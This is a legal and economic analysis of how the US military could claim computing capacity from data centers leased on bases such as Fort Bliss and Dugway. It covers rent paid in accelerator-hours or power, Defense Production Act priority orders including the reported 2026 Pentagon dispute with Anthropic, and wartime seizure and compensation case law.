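| Example site, 300 acres | $100,000 | $30 million | 1,142 | 2.3% |
| Dugway, 1,201 acres | $10,000 | $12 million | 457 | 0.9% |
| Fort Bliss, 1,384 acres | $10,000 | $13.8 million | 527 | 1.1% |
| Fort Bliss, 1,384 acres | $100,000 | $138 million | 5,266 | 10.5% |

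The share in the last row looks substantial only because the first phase would be small for so much land. If Fort Bliss reached 3 gigawatts, or about 1.5 million accelerators, the same 5,266 would be 0.35% of the site's accelerators.

The share of a data center's computing that its rent would cover is the rent per acre divided by the data center's sales per acre. The example site sells about $4.4 million of computing per acre each year, so the land would have to rent for about $438,000 an acre per year to cover a tenth of its capacity. Desert outside El Paso is worth much less than $2 million an acre, a price that data center land in northern Virginia has exceeded. Even at that price, a 6% yearly return would be $120,000 an acre, which would buy 2.7% of the computing.

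At $1.50 an hour instead of $3, the $3 million would pay for 228 accelerators. The Army could reasonably argue for a lower price than a small commercial customer pays, because it would be taking capacity for decades.

The value of the Army's share also depends on whether the lease states it in dollars, accelerators or a percentage. A fixed dollar amount buys more computing as prices fall, while a fixed number of accelerators soon becomes a claim on old chips unless the lessee has to replace them. A percentage grows with the site. At Fort Bliss, 1% would be 500 accelerators in the first phase and 15,000 at the full site. If the Army negotiates a percentage based on the small first phase and keeps it as the site expands, it could receive far more than the land is worth. Carlyle would presumably ask for a cap to prevent this.

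The lessee can pay only with capacity it controls. At the example site, the lessee rents all its capacity to one AI developer, so it would have to exclude the military's share from that contract or buy it back. Setting the share aside is easy before the developer signs but could be expensive afterward.

### Rent paid in power

At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's rent of $3 million buys 30 million kilowatt-hours. That is a steady 3.4 megawatts over the year, or about 89 megawatts over a 14-day outage, which is nearly all the electricity the example site uses. The same rent would buy 0.2% of the site's computing.

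A lessee would be unlikely to accept this exchange unless its plant had spare capacity. An accelerator uses 2 kilowatts, or 20 cents of electricity an hour, while its computing sells for $3 an hour. If the base needs 20 megawatts in an outage and the plant has no surplus, the lessee has to switch off 10,000 accelerators. Over 14 days it would lose about $10 million in sales while supplying electricity worth about $670,000. It would do better to build extra generation or find a customer that accepts interruptions in return for a lower price.

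The developers at Fort Bliss and Dugway may well have some surplus power. They are to build their own power supply "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the utility's meter, according to an Army press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers*. The bidding rules required plans for at least 100 megawatts of such generation, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. The Washington Times (2026) reported that developers might be able to sell excess power to local grids. In an outage, the base could take that excess without shutting down any of the data center's chips.

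If the plant has no spare capacity, a claim on its power reduces the computing available when the military may want both. A lease would need to state which loads come first, and the order might differ between a storm and a war. The base's hospital comes before a commercial customer's chatbot in a storm, but in a war the military might prefer to cut power to part of the base to keep some of the accelerators running.

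### The $500,000 limit

The Army could not easily use the lease to buy more computing than the rent covers. Under subsection (b)(7), a lease may not provide for the department to lease property back for more than $500,000 a year, or "otherwise commit" it to annual payments above that amount. At $3 an hour per accelerator, $500,000 pays for 19 accelerators for a year or the entire example site for 3 hours and 20 minutes.

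The limit applies to what the government pays, so it does not restrict computing that the lessee supplies as rent. But a guarantee that the military will buy a tenth of the site in wartime, at $131 million a year, has to go into a separate contract, which would come under the usual procurement rules and need money from Congress.

An option is a harder case. If the lease gives the government an option to buy 5,000 accelerators' worth of computing at a set price, the lease arguably commits the department to nothing until the government uses the option. An option to lease back a data hall for $10 million a year is more doubtful, since (b)(7) bars a lease from even providing for a leaseback at that price. A cautious government lawyer would put both options in a contract separate from the lease.

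### Reserving a larger share for emergencies

The simplest way for the military to get more computing in a war is to save unused hours in peacetime. If it saved all of its million accelerator-hours each year for ten years, it could run 5,000 accelerators for 83 days, or the whole example site for just over eight days. But it would have almost nothing saved if a war began in the first year, and by the tenth year it would be relying on the lessee to honor a $30 million debt.

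Alternatively, the lessee could pay part of its rent by promising a much larger share in emergencies only. Suppose the promise covers one 90-day emergency with a 2% chance of happening in any year. At $3 an hour, the expected cost of reserving one accelerator is:

0.02 × 2,160 hours × $3 ≈ $130 a year

On that basis, $3 million of rent would reserve about 23,000 accelerators, or 46% of the site. That estimate is too high, because a customer that lost its chips halfway through training a model would want far more than $3 an hour in compensation, and the lessee would want to be paid for the uncertainty. If each displaced hour cost the lessee $15, the same rent would still reserve about 4,600 accelerators, or 9% of the site. That is roughly forty times as many as the rent would cover if the military took its computing evenly through the year.

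Section 2667 does not settle whether such a promise counts as rent. A lessee could argue that keeping capacity available is itself a service, which item (F) lets the Secretary accept. But (b)(4) requires payment of at least fair market value, and if no emergency comes, the government will have leased its land for 50 years and received no computing. The promise would be easier to defend if the lessee paid the full market rent in the ordinary way and offered the emergency share on top, perhaps to win the site over a rival bidder.

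The military could also pay for the emergency share under a standby contract, much as it does with airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. In either case, the lessee's contract with its compute customer must allow the interruption. Without such a clause, an AI developer that rents the whole site could hold the lessee liable for every accelerator the lessee gave up.

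## Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can buy computing ahead of a data center's existing customers, even if their contracts do not allow the interruption. The government pays the normal price, and the Act protects the operator if a displaced customer sues. A Title I order suits a military that wants computing quickly from a company that already sells it, but is much less useful for obtaining an AI developer's model on terms the developer rejects. The Act applies to data centers on private land as well as those on bases, so a federal site adds little to the government's legal power.

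### How a rated order works

Section 101 of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4511, lets the President require a company to accept a contract that promotes the national defense and to perform it before other work. It also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities among users. The Act defines "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Schadlow notes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that the government has used the Act in hundreds of ways, some only loosely related to defense.

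Executive Order 13603 of 2012 divides these powers among departments by type of resource. The Energy Department handles energy, Transportation handles civil transport, and Commerce handles most other resources, which would include computing. FingerLakes1.com's *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) describes a September order that lets Interior and Energy use certain energy powers independently of each other. Commerce lets the Pentagon and several other agencies place orders under its rules, 15 CFR part 700. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of these orders a year, mostly for routine military purchases.

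A rated order needs a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the order is binding under the Commerce Department's rules. "As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. The rating starts with DO or DX. DO orders take priority over unrated work, and DX orders take priority over both. The Pentagon's top two officials decide which programs are important enough for DX.

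Suppose the Air Force sends the lessee of the example site a DO order for 5,000 accelerators, a tenth of the site, for one year. The order would go through four steps:

1. The lessee has 15 working days to accept or reject the order, and must give written reasons if it rejects. For a DX order it would have 10.
2. If the lessee cannot deliver by the requested date, it has to offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot give its unrated customers' work as a reason for delay.
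3. The lessee changes its schedule as far as the order requires and no further. It has no unsold capacity, so all 5,000 accelerators come from the AI developer that rents the site.
4. The Air Force pays what a comparable unrated customer would pay. At $3 per accelerator-hour, that is $131 million for the year, which Congress must already have appropriated.

If the lessee needs spare parts or more accelerators to fill the order, it has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers, who must then serve it first. The fiber-optic connection may need separate action, because communications services have their own priority system.

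Fifteen working days, or three weeks, is a long time at the start of a war. For emergency preparedness, the rules allow much shorter deadlines of six hours if a disaster or attack has already happened and 12 hours if one is imminent. An overseas war that had not reached the United States might not qualify for these deadlines.

A company that willfully refuses a valid order faces a fine of up to $10,000, which the example site earns in sales every four minutes. Individuals can also go to prison for up to a year, and the government can ask a court to order the company to perform. Executives would probably worry much more about prison and a court order than about the fine.

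### When a supplier can refuse

Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order on several grounds. Three of them matter most for a data center:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The lessee of the example site sells accelerator-hours, so none of these grounds would help it much. If it instead rented out a powered building to a tenant that brought its own chips, as in many private data center leases, the lessee could reject an order for accelerator-hours because it would not sell any. The Air Force would have to send the order to the tenant.

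If the tenant is an AI developer that uses every chip for its own training and products, it could reject the order under the own-use ground. It would lose part of that protection if it had sold some of its capacity. A supplier that has made such sales in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share it sold, whichever is greater. For example, a developer that resold 5% of the example site's capacity in each of those years would have sold:

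2 × 5% × 438 million = 43.8 million accelerator-hours

That is enough to run 5,000 accelerators for a year, so the developer would have to accept the whole Air Force order.

A supplier can ask Commerce for an exception if an order would cause it exceptional hardship, but it has to keep complying while it waits for an answer.

These grounds for refusal come from Commerce's rules rather than from the Act, so Commerce could narrow them by changing its rules. Section 101 of the Act lets the President require acceptance from anyone the President finds "capable" of performing the contract. The Act also lets Commerce skip advance public comment on rule changes in urgent circumstances. A company could therefore rely on the current grounds in the first weeks of a war, but perhaps not by the second year.

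The government has previously placed a priority order for a product the company did not already make. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services, which has similar rules for medical supplies, placed a $489 million rated order with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. General Motors had already started preparing to build them with a ventilator maker, so the order did not test whether a carmaker could refuse.

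### What happens to the displaced customer

Under 50 U.S.C. 4557, a company is not liable for damages for any act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. The AI developer at the example site therefore could not recover damages from the lessee for the 5,000 accelerators it lost.

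If each interrupted accelerator-hour costs the developer $15, losing 5,000 accelerators for a year could cost it $657 million, although it would presumably stop paying the lessee $131 million for them. The lessee would collect the same $131 million from the Air Force. Lenders should therefore find rated orders much easier to accept than revocation, because the lessee keeps the site and its income, and the Air Force is unlikely to go bankrupt.

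The lessee would still have some risk. Its contract might let the developer leave if the developer loses a tenth of the capacity for more than a few months, and the lessee's protection from damages probably does not force the developer to stay. The protection also covers only what the order requires. If the lessee used an order for 5,000 accelerators as an excuse to take back 10,000 and sell the other 5,000 at a higher price, the developer could sue over those.

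Courts have read the protection broadly in favor of suppliers. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over jets that arrived late while the manufacturer was prioritizing military work for the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court overturned the airline's damages award and accepted that government requests for priority could excuse the delay even without a formal rated order. A lessee would still be wise to ask for the order in writing.

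The protection does not make the government pay the supplier's other costs. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under government orders sought reimbursement for their settlement with veterans. The Supreme Court held that the Act gave them a defense against claims but no right to be repaid. A lessee that chose to compensate its customer, perhaps to keep the customer's business after the war, would pay for that itself.

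### Allocations

A rated order is a purchase that comes with priority. An allocation is a direction about how to divide capacity, and the government may not be the one buying it. Commerce's rules provide for three kinds:

| Allocation | General meaning | Possible use at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Reserve capacity for rated orders expected later | Keep 5,000 accelerators free for the military |
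| Directive | Take or stop taking a specified action | Stop training a commercial model for 60 days |
| Allotment | Limit how much goes to a specified use | Let consumer chatbots use at most 20,000 accelerators |

Commerce's rules let it issue allocation orders only if rated orders cannot meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. Of the three types of allocation order, a set-aside is the most useful to a military that expects to need computing but does not yet know how much. It could also be expensive for the lessee. Keeping 5,000 accelerators idle for 90 days would cost $32.4 million in sales, and because a set-aside is not a purchase, the lessee might have to seek payment separately.

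The President must make an additional finding before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The finding must state that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a requirement for every use of Title I, but section 101(b) requires it only for control of the civilian market. If every use required the finding, the Pentagon would need one for each of its routine orders.

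The Act sets no threshold for what counts as controlling the civilian market. A rule that divided all American cloud computing between military and commercial users almost certainly would count, and an order for a tenth of one data center clearly would not. An order for all 3 gigawatts once planned at Fort Bliss would be harder to classify.

Section 101(b) also may not apply to computing. It refers to a "material", while rented computing looks more like a service. But the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to using them, and running an accelerator for a customer could qualify. A cautious administration would make the finding anyway, since doing so is easy in a real shortage. President Trump made the finding for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency then restricted exports of some masks and gloves.

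In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposal for the annual defense bill that would limit this kind of control to one year. The President could extend it by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress that this was essential to defense. The combined limit of about 18 months would matter in a long war, but it would leave time for several large training runs.

### Title I in December 2026

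Title I is in force in early December 2026 but expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (Congressional Record, 2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September. The Senate passed this stopgap law 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

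Congress has usually renewed the Act, sometimes late. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, covering all of the Gulf War's air and ground campaign, and the second covered October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

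If the Act lapsed, the government could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The firm says agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under indefinite-delivery contracts that were already rated. These contracts set the terms once and let an agency order what it needs later. A military service that expected to need computing in a crisis could sign a rated one now, with a small minimum purchase, and have a good argument for using it during a lapse.

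The Congressional Research Service notes that the protection against lawsuits in section 4557 never expires. The government would also have other powers, including the President's power under section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act to place mandatory orders for the armed forces. But section 18 covers "articles or materials" and is a poor fit for rented computing.

The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. H.R. 7688 would also let the President use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit would hardly matter in a war, because the President could declare an emergency the same day. It would matter more before a war, if the military wanted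 to build up its computing during a slow-moving crisis. The President would then have to tie each order to an emergency, and the sanctions emergencies already in force might not fit.

### Whether the Act covers rented computing

A 2024 paper from Vanderbilt University argues that rented cloud capacity falls within the Act, and the Act's definitions support that view. The Act defines "facilities" to include buildings and other improvements to land, and services related to their use. A data center is a building, and renting out its machines is a service related to its use. The Act defines "services" to include any effort needed for national defense programs and activities, which covers running a military workload on commercial chips.

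The main argument against this reading is that Congress wrote the Act in 1950 for steel, aluminum and machine tools, and a court might hesitate to extend it to computing without clearer language. That argument seems weak for accelerator-hours, because they are a standard commercial product with a known price and delivery date, and the government has long used rated orders to buy services such as repair work. The argument is much stronger for AI models, where the government may want to change what the product does.

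President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the government's power under the Act to collect information, but did not require anyone to supply computing. Developers of the largest AI models had to report their training plans and safety tests, and companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar survey would help the military before a war, since the military can place a rated order only with a company it knows has the capacity.

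### Computing, existing models and new models

The government might want three quite different things from an AI company: accelerator-hours, an existing model on new terms, or a new model.

| Demand | Best ground for refusal | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours the company already sells | None, if the buyer pays the usual price | The company has to accept |
| An existing model, with restrictions removed | The buyer will not accept the regular terms of sale | Uncertain |
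| A new or retrained model | The company does not supply the item | The company can probably refuse under current rules |

The lessee already sells accelerator-hours, so a priority order for them only requires the lessee to serve the military first. The military could then run its own model or any other it has a right to use.

It is harder to say whether a developer must accept an order for an existing model. AI developers normally sell access on terms that prohibit some uses, and a developer could argue that these are regularly established terms of sale. Its case would be strong if it applied the same restrictions to every customer, but weak if it had already relaxed them for another government agency. The government could answer that "terms of sale" means price, payment and delivery, not what a buyer does with the product afterward. A steel company cannot normally reject a rated order because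 it objects to its steel being used in tanks. But a developer that hosts its own model keeps performing the service each time the military uses it, so the comparison with steel is less convincing.

How the developer restricts use of the model also matters. If the restriction is only a contract clause, the military can use the same model as soon as the clause is removed. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, removing the refusals requires new training, and the order is then for a different product.

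The government's case is weakest for a new or retrained model. A developer that has never sold a model trained for targeting could reject an order for one because it does not supply that item. This argument would be harder for a developer that regularly customizes models for clients, because it already supplies that service. Either developer might also claim that the First Amendment protects its choices about how a model responds. Section 101 excludes contracts of employment, so the government could not use it to stop engineers from resigning. Resignations could be more disruptive than at General Motors, which needed factory workers to make its ventilators, because a frontier AI model may depend on a few hundred people whom other companies would be eager to hire.

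### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The military already had the model, so the dispute was over the second kind of demand in the table.

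Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would reportedly either use the Act to compel it or designate it a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of defense work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

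The Pentagon chose the designation and did not follow its threat with a Title I order. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute. Both cases were about excluding Anthropic from government work, so the rulings do not settle whether Title I can force a developer to drop its restrictions.

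Other AI companies were willing to supply the Pentagon, so it had an easier option than a test case. If one model were clearly better than the rest during a war, the Pentagon would have a stronger reason to try compulsion. A compulsory order would go to the developer wherever its servers were, so it would not matter whether they were on a base.

### Title III and the energy determinations

The President recently invoked the Act for energy, but under Title III, which expands supply. Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that produce what national defense needs. In April 2026 President Trump signed a series of Title III determinations. In one, he found that capacity to process, store and transport natural gas, including liquefied gas, was essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service.

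Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reports a further determination in October that treats shortfalls in energy production as a risk to national defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes one recent use of the act's funds, a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

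None of these determinations gives the government a claim on anyone's accelerators. They could help a leased data center indirectly, because many of the planned sites need large new power plants and some of those will probably burn gas.

Title III could pay for computing as well. The government could subsidize extra accelerators at a leased site in return for a right to use them in a crisis. But purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall currently need an act of Congress, unless the President waives the requirement in an emergency. With $50 million, the government could buy about 1,700 accelerators at $30,000 each, or 3% of the example site. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act's programs in fiscal 2027. The largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, strategic materials and munitions.

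### What a federal site adds

The government can send a rated order to any capable supplier in the country. If the military needs 5,000 accelerators, it can order them from a commercial cloud company's existing data centers without leasing any land.

Whether a company can reject a priority order depends more on how it uses its chips than on who owns the land. Meta's 1-gigawatt data center in El Paso will have about ten times the power of the example site. If Meta uses all of that capacity for its own services, it could reject an order for accelerator-hours on the own-use ground. A smaller data center that rents its capacity to customers would have to accept the same order, whether it was at Fort Bliss or across the road from the base.

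The lease can still make Title I work better. The Army could require the lessee to offer at least a tenth of its capacity for sale, so that the own-use ground would not apply to that tenth. It could also require every customer contract to acknowledge rated orders and state which workloads stop first, and require the lessee to test a secure military connection once a year. The government can make these terms a condition of a lease on a base, whereas on private land it would have to pay the company or persuade it some other way to accept them.

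Location matters most for electricity. The Energy Department can use its priority powers to direct energy supplies, and in early 2001 the government used the Act to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to a California utility close to bankruptcy. But if the grid fails, electricity ordered from a power plant 50 miles away will not reach the base, while a plant on leased land can already have a direct line to the base.

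## Seizing a data center and paying for it

A seizure takes control of a data center away from the lessee, while a rated order only changes whom the lessee must serve first. The President generally cannot order a seizure without a law from Congress, and none of the seizure laws still in force clearly covers a data center. The closest fit is a 1917 law on wartime factories. Whichever law it used, the government would have to pay, and six months of the example site would cost about $657 million at $3 per accelerator-hour.

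### The steel mills case

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the main steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract. The union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

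The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or from the Constitution. The government did not rely on a statute, and Black found no such power in the Constitution, because command of the armed forces does not include taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. He said that earlier cases about commanders "engaged in day-to-day fighting in a theater of war" did not apply. The ruling therefore probably does not stop an officer from taking trucks near a battlefield, but in most wars a data center in Texas would be far from the fighting.

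Courts now rely most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, the President's power is at its greatest. A seizure under a statute would have the "strongest of presumptions" in its favor.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
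3. If the action goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the President's power is "at its lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had already provided ways to obtain property for defense, including the seizure of plants that refused government orders, and Truman had used none of them. Several laws of this kind are still in force, so seizing a data center without meeting their conditions could also fall into the third category.

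The President's lawyers would answer that these laws do not mention computing, so Congress has left the matter open. They would have a somewhat better case than Truman's lawyers did, because in 1947 Congress had specifically rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes, and it has never rejected seizure of data centers. Even so, the argument would only place the seizure in Jackson's second category, where the President's power is uncertain, and under Black's reasoning the lawyers would still need to find that power in a statute or the Constitution.

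### The requisition power that lapsed

Title II of the Defense Production Act let the President requisition property, but Truman chose not to use it. The government described its seizure procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The Supreme Court therefore had no reason to decide whether Title II was valid, and it did not rule on the question. Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*, makes a common mistake in writing that the Court struck down the Act's property seizure provisions in 1952.

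Congress let Title II lapse on 30 June 1953. It formally repealed the title in 2009 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Congress can pass a new requisition law whenever it has the votes, which might not be true if the Court had struck Title II down. It passed the original Defense Production Act in September 1950, about eleven weeks after the Korean War began, so a President in a major war might have to wait only a few months for a similar power.

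### The laws that remain

| Law | Trigger | What the government can take | Fit with a data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 2663(a) | War or imminent war, for immediate possession | Land for forts, training camps, and munitions plants with their power | Poor |
| 10 U.S.C. 2663(d) | Urgent need to keep a base operating | Any interest in land | Good for a power plant, poor for chips |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War or imminent war, and a refused order | Plants that can make arms or necessary supplies | Doubtful |
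| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | An unfilled order; no war needed | A plant, mine or other facility | Doubtful |
| 50 U.S.C. 82 | War | Any factory | Arguable |
| 47 U.S.C. 606(d) | War or threat of war | Wire communication facilities | Network equipment only |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Emergency over a foreign threat | Property with a foreign interest | None if the owners are American |

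**Land.** Under the U.S. Code's *Land acquisition authorities* section, a military department can ask a court to condemn any interest in land, including a data center's leasehold or the temporary use of a site. In a war, the government can take the land as soon as it files the petition, but only for the purposes listed in subsection (a). Training recruits is one of those purposes, so the Army could quickly take the example site's 300 acres for that. To take the site for computing, it would have to argue that a data center manufactures "munitions of war", and that argument seems weak even if the site trains targeting models.

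The department normally has to try other options, offer the owner fair market value, report to Congress and then wait 21 days before going to court. If the need is vital to national security and delay would do harm, the Secretary can go to court first and report within seven days.

Subsection (d) is more useful on a base because it lets the Secretary acquire land urgently when this is "required to maintain the operational integrity of a military installation". If the base relied on the lessee's power plant, the Secretary could easily justify taking the plant during a long outage, but would find it much harder to show that the base needed 50,000 accelerators to keep operating. Subsection (d) does not provide for immediate possession, but the Declaration of Taking Act generally lets the government take title once it files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the compensation.

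Under either subsection, the government gets the land, the buildings and whatever is fixed to them. The lessee would argue that the accelerators are movable equipment and would take them away, as it could after a revocation.

**Plants that refuse orders.** *Industrial mobilization* (10 U.S.C. 4882, formerly 2538) lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses a wartime order for arms or "necessary supplies". *Utilization of industry*, section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, allows mandatory orders for the armed forces. If a company fails to fill one, the President can take possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and operate it.

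A data center is clearly a facility, but both laws depend on an order for goods, and accelerator-hours are not goods. The government could instead order a trained model, which a company can at least deliver as a file. At the example site, however, the lessee does not make models, and the AI developer that does owns no plant there.

Section 3816 is also slow for large orders. If an order will cost more than $25 million, the President has to notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of congressional session, during which either House can block it. For $25 million, the government could rent the whole example site for about a week. The Supreme Court ruled against one-house vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so either House's power to block an order is probably invalid, but the waiting period may survive.

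A company can avoid seizure under either law by filling the order. The government often used powers like these in the Second World War against companies that performed badly. In December 1943 it took over a Los Angeles shipyard because of high costs and delays, and had another shipbuilder, Todd, run it for the rest of the war, according to a list of seizures attached to the Supreme Court's *Youngstown* opinions. If one of these laws did cover computing, the government could similarly have a rival cloud company run a failing data center.

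In time of war, a 1917 law, 50 U.S.C. 82, lets the President requisition "any factory", even if the government has no contract with its owner and the owner has not refused an order. The law's definition of a factory, as FindLaw reproduces it, includes a building used for "manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process". Training an AI model is a process in everyday language. The law also covers a "part thereof", which would let the government take one data hall and leave the rest.

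The lessee would argue that the law is about ships and war material, and that its definition also lists workshops, engine works and shipyards. Courts often read a general term in a list to match the specific ones around it, which would limit "any process" to industrial processes. The lessee could also argue that "time of war" means a declared war, and Congress last declared one in 1942. Despite these weaknesses, this law probably gives the government its best argument for taking a whole data center with its chips.

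**Communications.** Section 606 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code lets the President close or take control of wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or threat of war. This power probably covers a data center's fiber connection and routers but not its accelerators, which perform calculations rather than carry messages. The President could therefore use it to cut the AI developer off from the accelerators, but probably not to run military work on them. The President can also take control of radio stations in any proclaimed national emergency, but that power matters little for a site connected by fiber.

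**Foreign interests.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Blocking freezes the property but does not let the government use it. During armed hostilities, the President can also confiscate the property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that took part in attacks on the United States. Neither power would apply to the example site if its lessee, lenders and customer were all American. If a hostile state's investment fund owned some of the accelerators, the government could freeze them but would need the confiscation power to use them.

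### How courts price temporary use

The Supreme Court worked out what just compensation means for a temporary taking in three disputes from the Second World War.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945) arose when the government took about 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors held on a 20-year lease. The government filed its petition on 8 June 1942, a court granted possession the same day, and General Motors had emptied the space by 19 June. A jury awarded $38,598, roughly a year's ordinary rent for bare floor space. General Motors had offered to prove that it spent more than $46,000 on moving and lost more than $31,000 in fixtures, while still owing its landlord about $40,000.

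The Court held that the government owed what a long-term tenant would charge someone to use the space for a short time, not the ordinary long-term rent. Such a tenant would take its moving costs into account. The government also owed for damaged fixtures, but not for lost business or goodwill.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court made a partial exception for lost business in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States*. The Army had taken over a family laundry in Omaha in November 1942, kept most of its 180 workers and washed soldiers' clothes there until March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for excess wear on the machines. The Court accepted rent as the right measure, but ruled five to four that the company could also recover for lost customers if it had solid evidence that a buyer of the business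 would have paid for them. Justice William Douglas objected that the Army had never used those customers.

In 1943, the government took over a coal mine for five months to avert a strike. It left the managers in place as its agents and put up signs reading "United States Property!" In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this was a taking. The government would probably need the lessee's staff to run a seized data center, but under this ruling it could not avoid paying by leaving them in place.

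Four justices thought the government had to bear the mine's losses, as any other proprietor would. Justice Stanley Reed, whose vote decided the case, would have charged it only for losses its own actions caused. The mine had lost $36,129 in total, and the company kept an award of $2,241, mainly for a wage increase made during the seizure to comply with a government board's decision.

### The bill for six months

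Suppose the government seizes the whole example site for six months, or 4,380 hours, and a court uses the market price of computing:

50,000 accelerators × 4,380 hours × $3 = $657 million

In *United States v. New River Collieries Co.* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court held that if property has a market price at the time and place of the taking, that price is just compensation. The lessee sells accelerator-hours, so it would ask for their market price. The government would dispute which price applies and what it includes.

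| Assumption | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour at $3 | 219 million hours × $3 | $657 million |
| Bulk price of $2 | 219 million hours × $2 | $438 million |
| Only 80% of hours would have sold | 175 million hours × $3 | $526 million |
| Government pays for electricity itself | $657 million − $44 million | $613 million |
| 5% of the chips ruined | $657 million + $75 million | $732 million |
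| Wartime price of $6 | 219 million hours × $6 | $1.3 billion |

A court could well award less than $657 million, because a customer renting 50,000 accelerators at once would normally get a discount, and the $3 price covers electricity and staff that the government might pay for directly. The electricity deduction assumes 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A wartime shortage of computing could raise the compensation more than any other factor. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat taken in the Second World War, the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for the part of a price rise that its own wartime demand had caused. To apply that rule to computing, a court would have to separate the effect of military demand on prices from the effect of demand by AI companies, which might also be bidding prices up.

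The lessee would probably recover little for lost customers. It has only one customer, and the market price of an accelerator-hour already reflects what the business can earn. Adding compensation for lost customers could count the same earnings twice, which the Court warned about in *Kimball Laundry*.

In a long war, the government might prefer to take the site permanently. The chips would cost about $1.5 billion and the building about $1 billion, together less than two years of rent at $3 an hour. The government would also avoid paying moving costs, which *General Motors* excludes from compensation for a permanent taking.

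The lessee might have to wait years for the full amount. The Supreme Court decided *Kimball Laundry* almost seven years after the Army took over the laundry, and then sent the case back to the lower court. An owner who disputes the President's figure receives half of it under the factory law, or 75% under the communications law, and sues for the rest. If the President set the figure at $657 million, the lessee would get about $329 million or $493 million at first. Either amount would comfortably cover six months' interest on a $2 billion loan, so lenders have less to fear from a lawful seizure than from a revocation that pays nothing.

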